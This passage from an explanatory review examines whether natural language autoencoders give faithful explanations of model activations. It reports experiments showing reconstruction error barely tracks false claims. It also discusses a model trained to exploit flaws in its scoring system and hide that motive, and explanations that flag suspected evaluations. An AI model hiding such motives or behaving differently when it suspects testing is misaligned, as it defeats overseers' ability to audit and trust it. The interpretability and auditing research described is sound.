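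But they judged only the text of the explanation. They would still have agreed that it mentioned a suspicion of a test even if the verbalizer had produced that text from an activation containing no such suspicion. The human graders also belonged to the team that built the system, so their agreement doesn't show how a naive listener would interpret the same text.

### One false claim among nine

Denamganaï's draft of October 2026 tests whether the reconstruction error can be used to distinguish a true account from a false one. He used a released verbalizer and reconstructor for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and activations from near the end of real conversations with chatbots. The verbalizer's explanation counted as the true account. The reconstructor also served as the model listener. It turned each candidate account into an activation and selected the account whose activation had the smaller angle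 to the real one.

The identification test compared the true account with accounts of activations from other conversations. The true account won all 320 comparisons, eight in each of 40 conversations. The discrimination test compared it with versions that differed by one false claim, and it won 60.2% of the comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The 95% interval, based on 35 conversations, runs from 47.1% to 72.8%. The listener may therefore have discriminated no better than chance or moderately better, but it was much worse at discrimination than at identification. The scores with one, two and four false claims were all between 56% and 65%.

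One explanation made nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. The rival explanation was identical except that it said "copyright" instead of "trademark". A lawyer would consider that a serious error, but it changed only one claim and very little of the wording. The table shows how much different changes increased the angle between the rebuilt and real activations, averaged across conversations.

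| Change to the account | Increase in the error |
|---|---|
| One word swapped mechanically | 0.05° |
| One claim made false | 0.06° |
| Light paraphrase with every claim still true | 1.78° |
| Replaced by the account of another activation | 23.86° |

Part of the reason is geometric. The rebuilt activation already misses the real one by about 22°. Changing one token (a word or part of a word) moves the rebuilt activation by about 1.6°, but almost at right angles to the existing error. The two angles combine roughly like the shorter sides of a right triangle, so the new error is about √(22² + 1.6²) = 22.06°, only about 0.06° more than before.

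The light paraphrase increased the error about 30 times as much as the false claim did. A verbalizer would therefore lose more reward for slightly rewording a true account than for writing "copyright" instead of "trademark". When the reconstructor picked from 40 activations, it chose the right one 94.9% of the time with the false accounts and 95.0% with the originals.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, also argue on conceptual grounds that a sentence can contain enough information to pick out an activation while giving a wrong explanation of what the activation does. They compare this to people's reports about their own minds, which can differ from the processes that govern their behaviour.

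### Unfamiliar wording and two failed predictions

Another model had written the false claims, so the reconstructor might have done badly on them because it was trained on the verbalizer's private way of writing. To check this, Denamganaï had the same model paraphrase true accounts from 60 conversations. The median paraphrase moved the rebuilt activation by only 2.1% of the angle between it and one rebuilt from another activation's account. The reconstructor identified the right activation among 40 in 91.7% of cases, the same rate as with the original accounts.

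Shuffling the words of an account caused a 15.2% loss, about seven times as much as paraphrasing, so the reconstructor depends more on word order than on particular words. The rivals had kept their word order, which makes a private code an unlikely explanation for the poor discrimination. Although the median loss from paraphrasing was small, about 5% of the paraphrases lost more than 25%, and a person could not have identified them from the text. The outside model also shares its original training with the verbalizer, so the two could share habits of wording that people lack.

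True accounts won 60.2% of comparisons with fluent false accounts, and 48% to 51% of comparisons with accounts altered by six kinds of mechanical word swap. Denamganaï had predicted that the fluent false accounts would be harder to reject, because their errors would be better hidden. He had also expected paraphrasing to do more damage than it did, because he thought the verbalizer and reconstructor would have developed a private code.

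This suggests that the reconstruction responds weakly to truth, since the swaps changed words without necessarily making a claim false. But the evidence is thin. In matched comparisons, the rivals were easier to reject by 10 to 15 percentage points (p = 0.048, 0.096 and 0.075), and none of these differences would be significant after the usual correction for three comparisons.

### How far the 60.2% can be trusted

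The test assumes that the verbalizer's explanation is true. Denamganaï counts a rival as false if its new content does not appear in the conversation, but verbalizers invent details too. If the conversation had been about patents, "trademark" and "copyright" would both be wrong, and the listener would have no reason to prefer either. If half of the altered claims had been false before they were altered, and the listener could only guess on those, an overall score of 60.2% would mean 70.4% on the claims that had been true. False explanations could therefore account for part of the poor result, but how much can't be determined from this experiment.

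It is also unclear what the score means for people. Denamganaï presents it as an upper limit on what a human reader could get from the explanation, because the reconstructor was trained with the verbalizer and the test compares the reconstructor's output with the real activation. But a person who had just read the explanation would immediately choose "trademark", since that candidate repeats the explanation word for word, and would score 100% without learning whether the explanation was true.

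The result is therefore stronger evidence about training than about human readers. It shows that the reward barely changes when one claim becomes false, so training the verbalizer on that reward does little to correct such an error. Denamganaï proposes adding a second reward for ranking true accounts above false ones.

A better way of reading the reconstructor's output might also help. In a related test, comparing angles scored 0.533 at separating true accounts from accounts with superficial changes, only slightly better than guessing, while a small classifier trained on the same output scored 0.903. The output may therefore contain information about truth that the angle doesn't capture, but nobody has yet tried the classifier on the fluent rivals.

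The experiment used only one released pair of models. All the rivals were edited versions of the verbalizer's own text, so their errors may differ from those a verbalizer makes by itself. A reader could also have caught every false claim by checking the conversation, so the experiment provides no evidence about claims that can't be checked this way, such as what the model intended to do next.

### Why a summary of the input can score well

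The target model computes its activation from the text it reads, and the reconstructor starts as a shortened copy of the same model. If the reconstructor reads something similar to the original text, it will tend to produce a similar activation. Chalnev points out that an exact copy of the text would make reconstruction trivial. Anthropic's explanations are too short to copy a long text, though they sometimes quote sentences from it. A summary has a similar effect to a copy but uses fewer words.

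An explanation can score 100% on identification while revealing only the topic. If one of 40 conversations is about trademark compliance and the others are about recipes, homework and holidays, the summary "the user wants help with trademark compliance" is enough to identify that conversation's activation. Anyone with the transcript could have written that summary, and it contains nothing about how the model processed the request.

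Released autoencoders seem to work largely in this way. According to Denamganaï, Anurin found that a reconstructor trained for one model could use explanations written for another, though performance dropped by the equivalent of roughly 20% to 60% of the improvement from the main training. Both models can read the same text but presumably process it differently, so explanations that work for both are probably mostly about the text. Anurin also found that the explanations relied heavily on invented quotations from the input.

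*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reading activations adds anything to reading the text. It studies two other methods, Patchscopes and LIT, which also use a language model to put activations into words. A typical question asked for the currency of a country that the text mentioned. With Llama 3.1, an open model, LIT answered 64% of questions correctly on average and Patchscopes 38%. Llama 3.1 also scored 64% when it received only the text and the question, so a good score on this test doesn't require access to activations.

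Tools that answer questions about activations can have the same problem. A tool may recover nearby text from the activation and answer by paraphrasing it, which *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls *text inversion*.

### When the verbalizer answers from its own knowledge

A verbalizer can also add information that was never in the activation. If it infers that the input was "4 × 7 =", it can do the multiplication itself and report 28, so a reader can't tell whether the target model had also computed the answer.

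Li and colleagues tested for this with invented facts about invented people, such as their favourite foods and sports. When they taught these facts only to the target model, neither LIT nor Patchscopes got any answers right. When they taught the facts only to the verbalizer, a faithful translator should have scored close to 0, but LIT scored between 12% and 45% and Patchscopes between 24% and 50%, depending on the type of question. Each type had at most ten possible answers, so some of this could be luck, especially for Patchscopes, which gets many attempts at each question. The higher scores are hard to explain unless the verbalizer was using its own knowledge.

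These results may not carry over directly to natural language autoencoders, which are trained differently. But an autoencoder's verbalizer starts as a copy of the target model, so it shares nearly all of that model's knowledge. This makes it especially hard to tell whether a fact in an explanation came from the activation.

Explanations can also omit information that an activation contains. Chalnev gave his target model sums with two-digit answers, and the descriptions never included the correct answer. Yet a *linear probe*, a simple classifier trained on the activations, identified the first digit every time. The probe also identified the language of a text 99.5% of the time, while a model reading the descriptions was right 50.7% of the time, close to chance. Training on multilingual text raised the model's accuracy to 78.5%. Someone who already knows what to ask about an activation will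 usually do better with a probe.

### The case for using the explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for themes and don't recommend taking each sentence literally, because claims about the general subject of a text were more often true than claims about names or quotations. Even the false claims were usually related to the text. In the Korean example, the explanation gave the wrong source but correctly described the text as being about historical records of the Joseon dynasty.

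They also give more weight to claims that recur. When they ran the verbalizer on the last ten tokens of a text, claims that appeared in several explanations were more likely to be true. But the explanations aren't independent. The same verbalizer produced them all, from activations that the target model computed from almost the same text, so a mistake could recur too.

Removing a true claim from an explanation increased the reconstruction error more than removing a false one. This is consistent with the trademark example, because deleting "trademark" removes the detail altogether, while replacing it with "copyright" keeps the subject close to what it was. The difference was noisy for individual texts, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the reconstructor only a weak check on any one claim. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) uses a similar measure to examine 1,517 claims. It defines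 a claim's *grounding* as how much the reconstruction worsens when the claim is reversed, and distinguishes this from whether the claim is true of the world.

The best evidence for the explanations comes from cases where other methods supported them. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to a message written in English. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the reply began, so the researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language. They later found such examples in the training data. In another case, a faulty tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. The explanations suggested that the model had worked out the answer in advance, and a separate method for tracing influences inside the model supported this.

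Such cases show that the explanations can produce good leads, but finding out how often the leads are wrong would require following up a representative sample of explanations and counting the failures.

### Evidence that goes beyond the text

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a plain-language account of the research, reports that explanations mentioned evaluations for 26% of problems in a popular coding benchmark but for less than 1% of ordinary conversations. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to make them more realistic, the rate stayed the same or fell in all eleven evaluations.

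A verbalizer that only summarized the input could produce both of these patterns, since a benchmark problem looks different from an ordinary request. In a third experiment, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues left the prompts alone and added a direction associated with being tested to the model's activations. The verbalizer then mentioned evaluation more often in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting the direction made it do so less often. This is better evidence that the verbalizer reads something in the activation, but it doesn't show that a mention in an unaltered run is correct. The researchers also warn against treating the percentages as measures of how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

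They also edited explanations to see whether this changed a model's behavior. While Claude Opus 4.6 was composing a rhyme, the explanation indicated that it planned to end with "rabbit". The researchers replaced references to rabbits with references to mice, passed both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation. The model then usually stopped using "rabbit", and the change worked as intended about half the time. The edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely, so in another experiment they changed "reward" to "penalty" in explanations about a prompt that rewarded even numbers. The model became more likely to give the odd number that the user had asked for, although the edit had not mentioned odd numbers.

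In an auditing experiment, the researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit supposed flaws in the system that scored its answers and to hide this motive. A summary of an ordinary conversation would not have revealed the motive. An AI agent then had to discover it. Anthropic reports that agents with the explanations succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% for agents without them.

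But the verbalizer started as a copy of this model, so it inherited the hidden training. Its explanations may have come from that training instead of from the particular activation. The source matters little to an auditor who only wants to discover the motive, but an auditor who wants to know whether the motive affected a particular answer needs to know it.

### A test with human readers

Neither Fraser-Taliente and colleagues nor Denamganaï report a test in which naive human listeners used the explanations to choose between true and false accounts. Chalnev also relied on automatic scoring, as did Li and colleagues. A direct test would not be difficult to run for claims about the text. Someone who has the conversation but has not seen the explanation could write a true statement, such as "the user is asking about trademarks", and a false one that differs in a single detail. Listeners would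 read the explanation and choose between the two statements. Because the true statement would come from the conversation, listeners could not succeed just by matching it to an identical explanation. Other listeners would read shuffled explanations as a control.

Testing claims about the model's internal state requires a different kind of target. Denamganaï suggests changing the activations while keeping the transcript the same. For example, a tester could run the model on the same conversation twice, adding a direction associated with suspicion to its activations the second time, and ask listeners to match each explanation to its run. Anyone who had only the transcript would score 50% on average, so a reliably higher score would have to come from the explanations. The tester would first need independent evidence that the added direction had produced suspicion, and would also need to check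 that the altered activations still resembled those the verbalizer was trained on.
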